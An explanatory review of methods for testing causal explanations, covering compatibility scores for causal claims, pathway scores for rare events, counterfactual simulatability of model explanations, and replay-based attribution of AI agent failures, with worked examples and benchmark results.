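The idea of testing causal claims against each other comes partly from work on causal discovery algorithms, programs that infer from data which variables affect which. For most real data, nobody knows the true causal graph, so Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Compatibility*, proposed running an algorithm on different subsets of the variables and checking whether its answers agree.

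Suppose you run an algorithm on data about education, income and health, and the result is that income affects health. You then run it on data about smoking, income and health, and the result is that health affects income. If influence runs in only one direction, as these algorithms usually assume, the two results can't both be right. More data may not help, because the conflict can come from a false assumption in the algorithm rather than chance.

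Faller and colleagues tested this by running one algorithm on 100 simulated datasets where they knew the true graph. The algorithm tended to make more mistakes on datasets where it contradicted itself more, with a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for the number of links in the true graph. They also used the amount of contradiction to choose between two settings of the algorithm. This picked the better setting for 68% of the datasets and the worse one for 28%.

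Some algorithms always pass the test even though their graphs are almost uninformative. For example, an algorithm could put the variables in order by a simple rule, draw an arrow from each variable to every later one, and add possible confounding between every pair. Its graphs for different subsets would always agree.

### When pairs of claims imply a joint model

People and language models often find it easier to judge two variables at a time than to draw a whole graph. *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (Jahn and Janzing, 2026) therefore starts from claims about pairs of variables. Each claim gives a direction and a size, such as "raising income by one standard deviation improves health by 0.5 standard deviations". The size is the total effect, including any part that works through other variables.

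Their method needs a claim for every pair of variables, with directions that don't form a loop, and data on how the variables vary together. It also assumes that effects are linear, so doubling a change in the cause doubles the change in the effect. Under these conditions, exactly one linear joint model agrees with all the claims and fits the data. The claims therefore can't strictly contradict each other, but the joint model may be implausible.

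In their example, three variables are measured in standard deviations, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5 and a claimed effect of 0.5. We can call the variables education, income and health, in causal order. Each claim looks fine by itself, because an effect of 0.5 fully explains a correlation of 0.5 without any confounding.

The trouble appears when we combine them:

1. Education improves health by 0.5 in total. The part that works through income is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the direct effect must be the other 0.25.
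2. Education therefore raises income by 0.5 and, separately, improves health by 0.25. This alone gives income and health a covariance (a measure of how much they vary together) of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.
3. Income's own effect on health adds 0.5, for a total of 0.625.
4. The data show only 0.5, so hidden factors must contribute −0.125.

The compatibility score compares the unexplained covariance in the pairs with the unexplained covariance in the joint model. For each pair, we square both amounts and subtract the second from the first, then add up the results:

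score = sum of [(unexplained by the pair alone)² − (unexplained by the joint model)²].

Here the score is 0 − (−0.125)² ≈ −0.0156. A negative score counts against the claims.

This is suspicious because a joint model should normally need less confounding than the pairs do. If we look only at income and health, education is a hidden factor, so including it should help explain their correlation. In this example, including education means the model needs another hidden factor that happens to cancel education's contribution exactly.

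The problem disappears if the effect of income on health is only 1/3. The direct effect of education is then 0.5 − 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/3, and education contributes 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6 to the covariance of income and health. Adding income's direct effect of 1/3 gives the observed 0.5. The pair alone leaves a covariance of 1/6 unexplained and the joint model leaves nothing unexplained, so the score is (1/6)², or about 0.028.

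### How far to trust the score

Jahn and Janzing prove that true claims score above zero on average if the direct effects average zero and are independent of each other and of the hidden factors. In their simulations of linear systems, most of the true sets of claims scored above zero, and the share fell steadily as they added larger errors to the true effects. The test worked better with more variables and more causal links. Fewer than 100 data points were enough to get the sign of the score right in over 90% of cases.

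True claims can still fail this check. In the three-variable example, the hidden −0.125 could come from long working hours, which might raise income and damage health. If so, all three claims of 0.5 could be correct. More generally, true claims about three variables get a negative score when the hidden factors work against the known common cause and contribute more than half as much as it does.

False claims can also score very well. Suppose someone claims that raising income by one standard deviation makes health worse by a full standard deviation, and leaves the other two claims at 0.5. The pair leaves 1.5 of the covariance unexplained and the joint model leaves 1.0, so the score is 1.5² − 1.0² = 1.25. This is about 45 times the score for an effect of 1/3, which needs no hidden factors. Swapping education and health in the set with the 1/3 effect, so that health affects income and education,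 gives the same score of 0.028, because all three correlations are equal.

The sign of the score is therefore more informative than its size, and only a negative score counts as evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, Jahn and Janzing call a negative score "soft" evidence against the claims. It also doesn't identify which claim is wrong. In the original example, lowering education's effect on health to 0.25 would also remove the misfit, because the score would then be zero.

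### Ten models on country statistics

Jahn and Janzing tried the score on ten language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2 Thinking, Mistral Large 3 and the small Gemma 3 4B. They used seven variables from Gapminder, a collection of country statistics: population density, literacy, income, access to sanitation, smoking, happiness and life expectancy. They gave each model the correlations and had it put the variables in causal order and estimate the effect for each of the 21 pairs. They averaged the scores over 15 runs per model.

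Many of the models scored below zero. For comparison, Jahn and Janzing drew random effects that averaged zero and varied as much as the models' estimates, and these scored above zero. The more capable models tended to score higher.

The low-scoring models may still have been more accurate than random guessing. With three variables, random effects like these score above zero on average, whatever the correlations, unless their standard deviation is more than about 0.58. A model that reported the correlations as effects could never score above zero, because each pair would then look free of confounding. This mistake may explain many of the negative scores, since the correlations were in the prompt, but a model that made it could still be much closer to the truth than random numbers.

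The ranking of models also needs caution. A small Gemma model came first in the earlier version of the paper, which used five Gapminder variables. Only one of them, life expectancy, was among the later seven. Nobody knows the true effects in either set, so neither test can show whether higher-scoring models made more accurate claims.

### Yes-or-no claims

Most explanations don't give numbers, so Jahn and Janzing also developed a test for simpler claims. For each pair of variables, a model answers whether one affects the other, in which direction, and whether there is confounding. The answers have to follow three rules:

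- No variable can affect itself through a loop.
- If education affects income and income affects health, then education affects health.
- If education affects both income and health, then there is confounding between income and health.

The incompatibility score is the smallest number of links we would have to add or delete to satisfy all three rules. Suppose a model claims that education affects income and health, that income affects health, and that there is no confounding. These claims break the last rule, and marking income and health as confounded fixes this, so the score is 1. Finding the exact minimum can take far too long for large sets of claims, so Jahn and Janzing use a faster method that may overestimate it. In simulations, the score rose on average as they added more errors.

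The rules depend on the no-cancellation assumption that separate causal routes don't cancel each other out. For example, education might raise income, and income might increase smoking, while education also discourages smoking directly. If the two routes cancelled exactly, education would have no total effect on smoking. A model would then break the second rule by correctly answering that education affects income, that income affects smoking, and that education has no total effect on smoking.

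The wording of the questions can also make correct answers look incompatible. In the test, the language models were prompted to report confounding only if the causal effect left most of the correlation unexplained. In the version of the example with an effect of 1/3, income's effect explains two thirds of its correlation with health. A model following the prompt should therefore answer that there is no confounding, but the last rule requires the opposite answer.

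The most serious weakness is that a model can avoid contradictions by claiming links everywhere. It satisfies all three rules if it puts the variables in order, claims that each one affects all the later ones, and reports confounding between every pair. In the test, Jahn and Janzing collected ten sets of answers per model about the seven Gapminder variables, and the only set with a perfect score claimed every possible link. Gemma 3 27B claimed all or nearly all of the links in every run.

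They therefore also reported results for sets with no more than two thirds of the possible links. The best such set, from a Claude Opus model, scored 4. It contained 25 of the 42 possible links, 11 of them causal effects and 14 confounding. More capable models again tended to do better.

A limit on the number of links doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that denied every link would also get a perfect score. It would be absurd to deny any link between literacy and access to sanitation, which have a correlation of 0.80, but this version of the test doesn't use the data. It is also a poor test for causal over-attribution, since a model that nearly always answers yes will seldom contradict itself.

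### How much of a rare event does a story explain?

Explanations of accidents and breakdowns usually describe one chain of events instead of effects between many variables. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, propose a score for such stories. The story names one or more root causes, and the score measures how much of the outcome's improbability they account for:

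pathway explanation score = 1 − log P(the rest of the story, if we make the root causes happen) / log P(outcome).

The logarithm measures improbability in factors of ten. If an outcome has a 1 in 100 million chance, there are eight factors of ten to explain. If the rest of the story has a 1 in 100 chance given the root causes, two of those factors remain unexplained.

Haghighat and Janzing illustrate this with a chain of four abstract events. To make it concrete, suppose that a data centre goes offline:

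1. A storm cuts the power, which happens on 1 day in 1,000.
2. The backup generator gets a signal to start, which always happens after a power cut.
3. The generator fails to start, which happens 1 time in 1,000.
4. The batteries run out before engineers can fix it, which happens 1 time in 100, and the site goes offline.

If each event can happen only after the one before it, the chance of the outcome on a given day is 1 in 10⁸. Taking the storm and the generator failure as root causes leaves only the last step to explain, so the score is

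1 − log(10²) / log(10⁸) = 1 − 2/8 = 3/4.

The score depends on how many root causes the story names:

| Root causes | Chance of the rest of the story | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | 1 in 100,000 | 3/8 |
| Storm and generator failure | 1 in 100 | 3/4 |
| Storm, generator failure and the last step | Certain | 1 |

Anyone can therefore get a perfect score by calling every surprising event, including the outcome, a root cause. Haghighat and Janzing recommend choosing as few root causes as possible while keeping the score reasonably close to 1.

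Whether the outcome would have happened anyway matters for a causal explanation. A rare outcome is unlikely to happen without its cause, so the score gives some evidence about this, even though the formula seems to ignore it. Suppose an outcome happens 1 time in 148, its cause never makes it less likely, and there is no confounding. Haghighat and Janzing show that if a cause with a score of only 0.2 was present when the outcome happened, there is at least a 63% chance that the outcome would not have happened without it.

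### Strong links, weak whole

A story can have a low score even if each event explains the next one well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a meteorite hits an electrical substation on 1 day in a billion. One hit in 1,000 starts a fire, nothing else starts fires there, and a fire always cuts the power. Ordinary faults also cut the power on 1 day in 1,000. We can score the two links separately:

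- The hit raises the chance of a fire from 1 in 10¹² to 1 in 10³, which gives a score of 1 − 3/12 = 3/4.
- The fire raises the chance of a power cut from about 1 in 10³ to certainty, which gives a score of 1.

The whole story scores roughly zero because the chance that a hit leads to a fire and a power cut is 1 in 1,000, about the same as the chance of a power cut on any day. The hit looks like a good explanation of the fire because fires are rare, but power cuts are far more common and need much less explaining.

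A true story can have a low score. If investigators found the meteorite and the burnt substation, the story would be true, but its score would still be low because the hit alone doesn't make the rest of the story likely. Adding the fire as a root cause would raise the score to 1.

More often, a single weak causal link lowers the score. Haghighat and Janzing asked Claude Opus 4.5 to explain how an imaginary person in the US became homeless for a long time. In its story, a man with schizophrenia lacked steady access to medication, lost three jobs in a row, ran out of savings and was evicted. He had no family support because his parents were dead and his only sibling had cut contact after an incident during a psychotic episode. He lived on the streets for more than 18 months.

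They asked the same model, in separate conversations, how likely each step was to lead to the next:

| Step | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Untreated schizophrenia leads to the loss of three jobs | 0.55 |
| Losing the jobs leads to eviction | 0.80 |
| Eviction leads to the loss of family support | 0.05 |
| The loss of family support leads to long-term homelessness | 0.20 |

The product is 0.0044. Claude's estimate for the chance of long-term homelessness in general was 0.0005, so the score is 1 − log(0.0044) / log(0.0005), or about 0.29. The weak link is from eviction to the loss of family support. The man's illness explains why a sibling would cut contact, but the eviction doesn't. Haghighat and Janzing suggest adding a direct link from the illness or rewriting the description of the eviction. If the weak link had a probability of 0.5, the score would be 0.59.

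This is more useful than a low grade alone because it shows where the story needs work. Details that make a story vivid can also lower its score. For example, Claude kept its estimate for the first step below 65% partly because being fired three times requires being hired three times.

The score is uncertain, though. Claude gave a range for each probability, and combining the lowest and highest values gives scores from 0.15 to 0.39. In one conversation, it put long-term homelessness in the general population at about 0.2%, four times the figure used in the calculation. Using 0.2% instead lowers the score from 0.29 to 0.13. Haghighat and Janzing picked this story because it was instructive, so it doesn't show how often models write weak explanations.

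Asking a model for probabilities is likely a harder test than asking it whether each link is causal. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025), models wrote causal chains and then labeled each link separately as causal or not. They labeled most of their own links causal, which shows that their answers were largely consistent, but a model that has learned a false mechanism will also give consistent answers.

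### From text to variables

The linear test needs measurements of every variable and the pathway score needs probabilities, so neither can work from the text of an explanation alone. When records exist, an engineer can estimate these probabilities from the system's normal behaviour instead of asking the model. For instance, to test whether heavy traffic explains a slow website, they could check how often the site is at least this slow when traffic is at least this heavy. But there are few records from which to estimate how often a particular sequence of events leads to a war.

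Tests that compare claims also need enough claims. With only two variables, the joint model is the same as the pairwise one, so the compatibility score is always zero. A single explanation such as "Copper is a good thermal conductor" therefore can't be tested this way. Jahn and Janzing stress in their slides that the linear method needs a claim for every pair of variables, and they leave incomplete sets to future work. The number of claims required grows quickly, from 21 for seven variables to 190 for 20.

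Checking claims against each other also requires turning the text into variables, which can create or hide contradictions. *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts* (2025) warns that joining causal pairs into chains can fail when their contexts differ. One report might say that heavy rain filled a reservoir during a drought, and another that a full reservoir flooded a valley after a dam broke. Both can be right, but it doesn't follow that the rain in the first report caused a flood.

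Haghighat and Janzing suggest asking models to write their explanations as explicit pathways from the start. That would avoid some of the conversion, but each event still has to mean the same thing throughout. In the homelessness example, the question about the first step described the man as "fired from three consecutive jobs", while the question about the next step described him as unable to keep a job because of untreated psychotic episodes. Those are different events, so multiplying the two probabilities doesn't give the probability of either version of the story.

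## Can an explanation be tested by changing the system it explains?

We can test an explanation by changing the system it explains if we can restore the system, alter one thing and run it again. This is possible with language models and many software agents, but not with a bankruptcy or a war. These tests show whether an explanation predicts what the system does, or whether acting on a diagnosis fixes a failure, but an explanation can pass them and still be wrong about the cause.

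### Predicting the model's answers

Counterfactual simulatability measures how well an explanation of a model's answer lets a reader predict its answers to other questions. Yanda Chen and colleagues introduced the test in 2024 for yes/no questions. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A person or another model writes altered versions of the question.
3. A reader who has seen the explanation predicts the model's answer to each version, skipping any that the explanation doesn't help with.
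4. The model answers the altered questions, and we compare its answers with the predictions.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked whether dolphins swim. It answers yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to answer yes about starfish too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader, even though both answers are correct.

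Precision is the share of the reader's predictions that turn out right. Generality measures how varied the questions are that the explanation applies to:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of altered questions.

Suppose a model answers that Tom's fingers will burn and explains that copper conducts heat well. We replace the copper with silver, aluminium, brick and porcelain in turn. A reader of the explanation would predict burnt fingers for the two metals but not for brick or porcelain. If the model reacts only to the word "fire", it will answer "burnt" all four times. The reader's predictions then match two of the four answers, so precision is 50%. The questions differ by only one word, so their average similarity might be 0.9, which gives a generality of 0.1. An explanation about heat conduction in general would also apply to questions about saucepans and car seats, so it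 would score higher on generality.

A reader who ignored the explanation and guessed "burnt" every time would have been right about all four. To find out whether an explanation helps, we also need to know how well the reader predicts without it.

### Summaries and medical advice

A reader can't predict the exact wording of a summary, so Limpijankit and colleagues split each explanation into separate points. If a model explains that a summary should include the key event and any quotations, a reader should expect to find both in its summary of any article that contains them. The researchers test an explanation only on new articles that contain every point, and they measure precision as the share of those points that appear in the model's summary. For medical advice, they sort the points into details about the patient, which must appear in the new question, and suggestions, which should appear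 in the answer.

Student annotators checked the points in texts by GPT-4 Turbo:

| Task | Explanation written | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the summary | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | After the summary | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Before the advice | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | After the advice | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The medical scores may be low partly because a small change in the question can rightly change the advice. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up for longer. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it.

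The procedure also worked less well for medical advice. GPT-4 Turbo split 13 of 30 medical explanations incorrectly, compared with 1 of 26 for news, and only 52 of the 90 altered medical questions contained all the details they needed. However, precision rose to 1.00 when the model had its original explanation in the prompt while answering the altered questions, which suggests that the low scores mostly reflect the model's behaviour rather than faults in the scoring.

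The high scores for news are harder to interpret because the study has no baseline without the explanations. Most summaries mention the key event, so a reader could often have predicted that a summary would mention it without seeing an explanation.

### With and without the explanation

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measured how much explanations improve predictions of a model's answers. They gave three small open models Wikipedia passages and asked 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to the second question, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

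Some of the explanations were feature attributions, which name the parts of the input that most influenced the answer. The method finds these by altering pieces of the passage and measuring how the answer changes. The models wrote the other explanations themselves. The table shows how many percentage points each kind added to the share of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly:

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
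|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Model's explanation after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Rewording the evidence made it more fluent but removed most of its value. Explanations that the models wrote after answering also helped little, although such explanations had the highest precision in the news study. The tasks differ, but the contrasting results show why a baseline matters.

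Reasoning written before the answer may have helped partly by revealing facts about the passage. In one example, the other question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning already includes the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and this fact would help a reader predict any competent model's answer.

Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict another's answers. Reasoning from Llama improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage rather than anything specific to Llama.

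### When a model replaces the human reader

Limpijankit and colleagues found that when GPT-4 Turbo checked the points, it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. In news summarisation, its average kappa with the annotators was 0.61, compared with 0.54 between annotators. In medical advice, the figures were 0.65 and 0.74. The human average for news is low partly because one pair of annotators had a kappa of only 0.35.

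But the annotators only checked whether points appeared in texts and didn't have to predict what the model would write. The kappas therefore show that a model can do the checking, not that it would learn the same things from an explanation as a person would.

A model may notice clues that people miss, or know enough about the subject to predict the answer without an explanation. An explanation could help a model more or less than it helps a person, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely the two benefits match.

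The result can also depend on which model reads the explanation. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the reader, Llama's reasoning was still the most useful kind of explanation, with a gain of 17.9 points. Hong and Roth also trained a small model to imitate each larger model's answers, with and without explanations. Only the reasoning written before the answer consistently helped in training, even though the influential sentences had helped GPT-5-mini.

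A grading model may even pick the text it would rate highest instead of the one the task calls for. In *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*, Urban (2026) gave Selene-1-Mini, a small grading model, examples of one program's summaries and asked it to pick that program's summary of a new article from five candidates. It was right 6.4% of the time, well below the 20% expected from guessing.

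Adding the sentences or phrases that had most influenced the program left accuracy between 4% and 9%. Selene still chose the summary by Llama-3-8B, usually the most fluent one, at least 82% of the time. When Urban removed Llama's summaries, Selene most often chose the ones written by people.

Urban didn't test human readers, and the explanations might not have helped them either, because the summaries often drew on the same opening sentences of an article. But a score so far below chance suggests that Selene was judging quality instead of predicting which summary the program had written.

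### Explaining a model's general behaviour

Some explanations describe how a model behaves across many texts. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) build a graph of the ideas a model uses to classify texts, such as patients' descriptions of their symptoms. The model rewrites each text to change one idea at a time. For example, it might change a headache that gets worse in the light to one that started this morning.

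It is hard to change one idea in a text without changing others, so the researchers discard any rewrite that misses the intended idea or alters more than one or two others. They then fit a causal graph to the results. Nobody knows the true graph, so the researchers check whether the direct causes in the fitted graph are good predictors and whether the graph stays stable. The same model rewrites the texts and identifies the ideas in them, so one misunderstanding could affect both steps.

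Other explanations describe parts of a model. A program called a sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into features, patterns that may correspond to a topic or a type of phrase. A language model then usually reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common.

One way to score such a description is to predict from it which new texts will activate the feature, then run the model to check. The description "animals" would score poorly if the feature responded only to dogs and the new texts included other animals.

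Another way to test a description is to compare it with a reference description. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe features without seeing any example texts. On a test set with especially reliable references, a model with 27 billion parameters matched the reference for 49% of features, compared with 15% for a model with 1 billion parameters and the same amount of training. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't show that a description is correct, because the references are also guesses based on example texts. For example, both descriptions could be "legal documents" when the feature responds to long sentences.

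### Which step made the agent fail?

When a program fails a test, a programmer can change the suspect line and run the test again. An AI agent's failure is harder to trace, because a run may have dozens of steps and can turn out differently each time.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) created Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. They use the same rule as *AgentHallu*, blaming the earliest step whose correction would have led to success, and call this step the decisive error. But the three expert annotators didn't rerun the agents to check that the correction would have worked. They spent about 84 hours on the labels, were unsure about 15% to 30% of their original ones, and discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

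The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time. On failures of a hand-built system, one method came within five steps of the labeled step 43% of the time, although some of these runs were short enough to make that fairly easy.

A more basic limit is that a label based on the finished record of a run can't separate a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it, as *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out. Agents often fail to check their work properly even in successful runs, so a missing check in a failed run may have had nothing to do with the failure.

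A failure may also have no single right step to blame. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes MP-Bench, for which three experts separately marked every step they thought contributed to each of 289 failures. This took about 346 hours. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to search the web first would blame a different step from one who thought it reasonable to start with code.

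A model's score on MP-Bench depends on how well its ranking of the steps matches the experts', with the most weight on the top of the list. A perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs from a hand-built system, where a random ranking scored 0.13, and 0.79 on shorter runs from automatically built systems, where a random ranking scored 0.31.

In and colleagues conclude that models did badly on earlier tests mainly because those tests assumed a single right answer. Their results don't establish this, because the models, runs and scoring all differed, and 0.44 is far from a perfect ranking. The experts' disagreement may reflect mistakes as well as different reasonable views. Rerunning the agents could help distinguish mistakes from reasonable disagreement.

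### Labels from reruns

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, used reruns instead of experts to label more than 2,000 failures. They did this in two ways:

- For a failed run, DeepSeek-R1 saw the right answer and suggested a small correction to one step, starting with the earliest. The agents then continued from there. If they still failed, it tried the next step, until a correction led to success.
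- For a successful run, DeepSeek-R1 corrupted one step. If the agents then failed, that step became the label.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these failures and compared it with larger models. The table shows how often it and Claude Sonnet 4 named the labelled step without seeing the right answer to the task:

| Failures | AgenTracer's model | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built system | 20.7% | 19.0% |
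| Who&When, automatically built systems | 37.3% | 38.8% |
| AgenTracer, coding | 18.9% | 11.0% |
| AgenTracer, mathematics | 57.6% | 46.0% |
| AgenTracer, general tasks | 35.6% | 29.8% |

The trained model had a clear lead on AgenTracer's own failures but not on those that people had labelled. Some of its advantage may come from learning patterns specific to the automatic labels.

The procedure can also label the wrong step by chance. Suppose the agents succeed on 5% of reruns whichever step is corrected, and the real mistake is at step 21. The procedure tries 20 harmless steps before reaching it, and the chance that at least one of those reruns succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one does, the procedure stops there and labels a harmless step. The label could also be too early if a correction gave away part of the answer, although DeepSeek-R1 had instructions not to reveal the full solution.

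Another possible problem with planted faults is that the steps before the fault may also change if the agents repeat the whole task. According to *Attributing Agent Failures*, a newer collection with 12,326 labels, called Who&When Pro, avoids this by replaying the earlier steps exactly before planting each fault.

### Does the repair work?

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, score a diagnosis by trying it out, so they don't need labels. A model reads the record of a failed run, chooses one step and proposes a replacement action. A program restores the situation just before that step, and the original agent continues from the replacement five times. As a placebo, the agent also continues five times from its own original action:

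causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action.

In one run, an agent dealing with a late delivery failed to send the customer a complete email. Nine of the 13 models tested proposed a better email. With those emails, the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one when it repeated its original action, so the models scored 60 to 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead proposed changing a refund made one step earlier. The agent never succeeded with that change but succeeded three times without it, so Gemini scored −60.

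The placebo matters because agents often recover without help. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a random step, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without a placebo, a diagnosis that changed nothing could get credit for these successes.

Grok 4.7 scored highest across all 62 failures, with 51.3 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36.1, although the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

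Scoring by labels would have ranked the models differently. If the label were the step the other models chose most often, GPT-6 Astra would have come first instead of eighth. Labels can also reward always naming the last step. Canale and Soulis cite earlier work in which this shortcut matched 67% to 96% of the labels in existing collections. When they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step, its score for causal repair fell from 45.2 to 28.1.

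A successful repair shows that a model found a useful change, but not that it understood the cause. Two models that couldn't see images repaired failures on tasks with images about as well as the average model. Often, they only had to get the agent to open an image it had ignored.

The score also leaves out any written explanation. Canale and Soulis remove free-text reasons from the replacement action so that the model can't pass hints to the agent. A more direct test would give the explanation to another model and have that model choose the repair. This would need a baseline, since the other model might find the repair without the explanation.

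These tests depend on restoring the original situation. *ReplayRCA* uses a simulated environment and confirms that every earlier step gives exactly the same result as before. But real agents use websites that change and send emails that nobody can take back. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines how randomness and hidden information can make a reconstructed run differ from the original.

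### Generated test worlds

*ReplayRCA* uses OpsWorld, a simulation of an online shop's back office. A program generates each task, with traps such as an outdated refund policy or two customers with the same name. Another program checks whether the final refunds, stock levels and emails are right. Researchers can therefore create as many new tasks as they like, which makes it harder for models to succeed by memorising old ones.

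But a model can still learn patterns in how the program generates tasks. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in CLadder, a popular generator of yes/no questions about causes. Each question describes a causal graph and gives some probabilities, and the generator calculates the answer from them.

For many questions about average effects, comparing the first two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer. This shortcut would fail in the earlier exercise example, where diet accounts for the whole difference between the groups. A test on which the shortcut nearly always works can't show whether a model recognises confounding.

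Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features of the questions. It got 87% right, about the same as current language models. Removing the background conditions and causal graph, which a proper solution needs, lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When the researchers removed probabilities essential to the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

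Leading models scored 49% to 52% on CounterBench, a test similar to CLadder where guessing would get about 50%. Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned CLadder's patterns from published copies of its questions. The evidence is indirect, because outsiders can't inspect the training data of most leading models, but it is a good reason not to treat a high score on CLadder as proof of causal reasoning.

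Clarke and colleagues suggest three remedies. Researchers could build a generator realistic enough that any patterns in it also hold in the real world, but Clarke and colleagues consider this unlikely to work without data from real systems. Researchers could also keep the generator and its questions secret, or always compare language models with a simple classifier trained on the public questions. The same concern applies to OpsWorld, because Canale and Soulis have published its code and acknowledge that models could learn its structure.

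### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

We know exactly where a planted fault is, but it may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. AgenTracer doesn't show whether it is, because it reports accuracy by subject without separating planted faults from natural ones. A direct test would compare the same models on both kinds of failure from the same system.

The type of fault matters. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a system that plants faults in the responses that agents receive from their tools. When a tool failed outright, five agent set-ups passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests for each type of failure. They passed only 4.2 to 5.2 out of 10 when the tool returned bad data. Bad data, such as an old price, may look normal to an agent because no error message accompanies it. A test that plants only outright failures could therefore make an agent look much more reliable than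 it is.

Some real mistakes are hard to plant. In 17 of the failures in *ReplayRCA*, the agent never opened an attachment it needed. Corrupting one step of a successful run might not produce this failure, because the agent would have many later chances to open the attachment. Natural failures can also come from a misunderstanding that makes the agent repeat its mistake, whereas a planted fault interrupts an agent that was on course to succeed.

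However, natural failures become harder to collect as agents improve. Canale and Soulis had a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, make 210 attempts at OpsWorld tasks. Only three failures recurred consistently when the agent started the task over, and none passed the later check, which required that the agent rarely recover on its own.

Harder tasks would produce more failures, but each rerun would be slower and more expensive. Zhao and colleagues note that Who&When, AgenTracer and MP-Bench rely mainly on simple tasks, while real software work can involve changes to many files.

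### Failures with several causes

Suppose an agent refunds the wrong amount and also emails the wrong customer. If correcting either mistake leaves the other in place, the run still fails, so it has no decisive error under the definition in Who&When. *ReplayRCA* has a similar limit because it allows only one replacement action. This may be one reason 5 of its 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

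Sometimes correcting either of two mistakes would prevent a failure. For example, an agent might misread a price and then skip the check that would have caught the error. The rule in Who&When attributes the failure to the misreading because it came first, although adding a reliable check might prevent more future failures.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes dividing the credit between steps. The method reruns a step with the same agent, measures how the chance of success changes, and uses Shapley values when several steps interact. A Shapley value is the average difference that a correction makes over every order in which someone could add the corrections. Suppose that the agent with the wrong refund and email has these chances of success:

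| Corrections | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Refund only | 10% |
| Email only | 20% |
| Both | 90% |

Correcting the refund first adds nothing, and correcting it after the email adds 70 points, for an average of 35. Correcting the email first adds 10 points, and correcting it after the refund adds 80, for an average of 45. The two averages add up to the whole rise of 80 points.

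The Shapley values alone don't show how the causes combine. If success rises from 0% to 100%, two corrections get 50 points each whether the agent needs both or either would be enough. A developer needs to know which is true, so the success rate for each combination is worth reporting too. But each additional suspect step doubles the number of combinations. Ten steps have 1,024, and running each combination five times would take 5,120 reruns. *Causal Agent Replay* estimates Shapley values instead, but its evidence that this works comes from artificial systems with known causes.

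## How can a few human labels correct many model grades?

A few hundred human labels can correct the bias in thousands of model grades and give a fair estimate of the validity rate. But in most published tests, adding model grades has improved the estimate less than doubling the number of human labels would have.

### From a pass rate to a validity rate

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of valid explanations and 40% of invalid ones, and it passes 70% of a large set. If θ is the true validity rate, then

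0.70 = 0.90 × θ + 0.40 × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 60%.

So the raw pass rate is 10 points too high. But the correction depends heavily on the grader's error rates. If the grader actually accepts 50% of invalid explanations, the corrected pass rate is (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 50%.

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that many evaluations of language models still report the raw pass rate.

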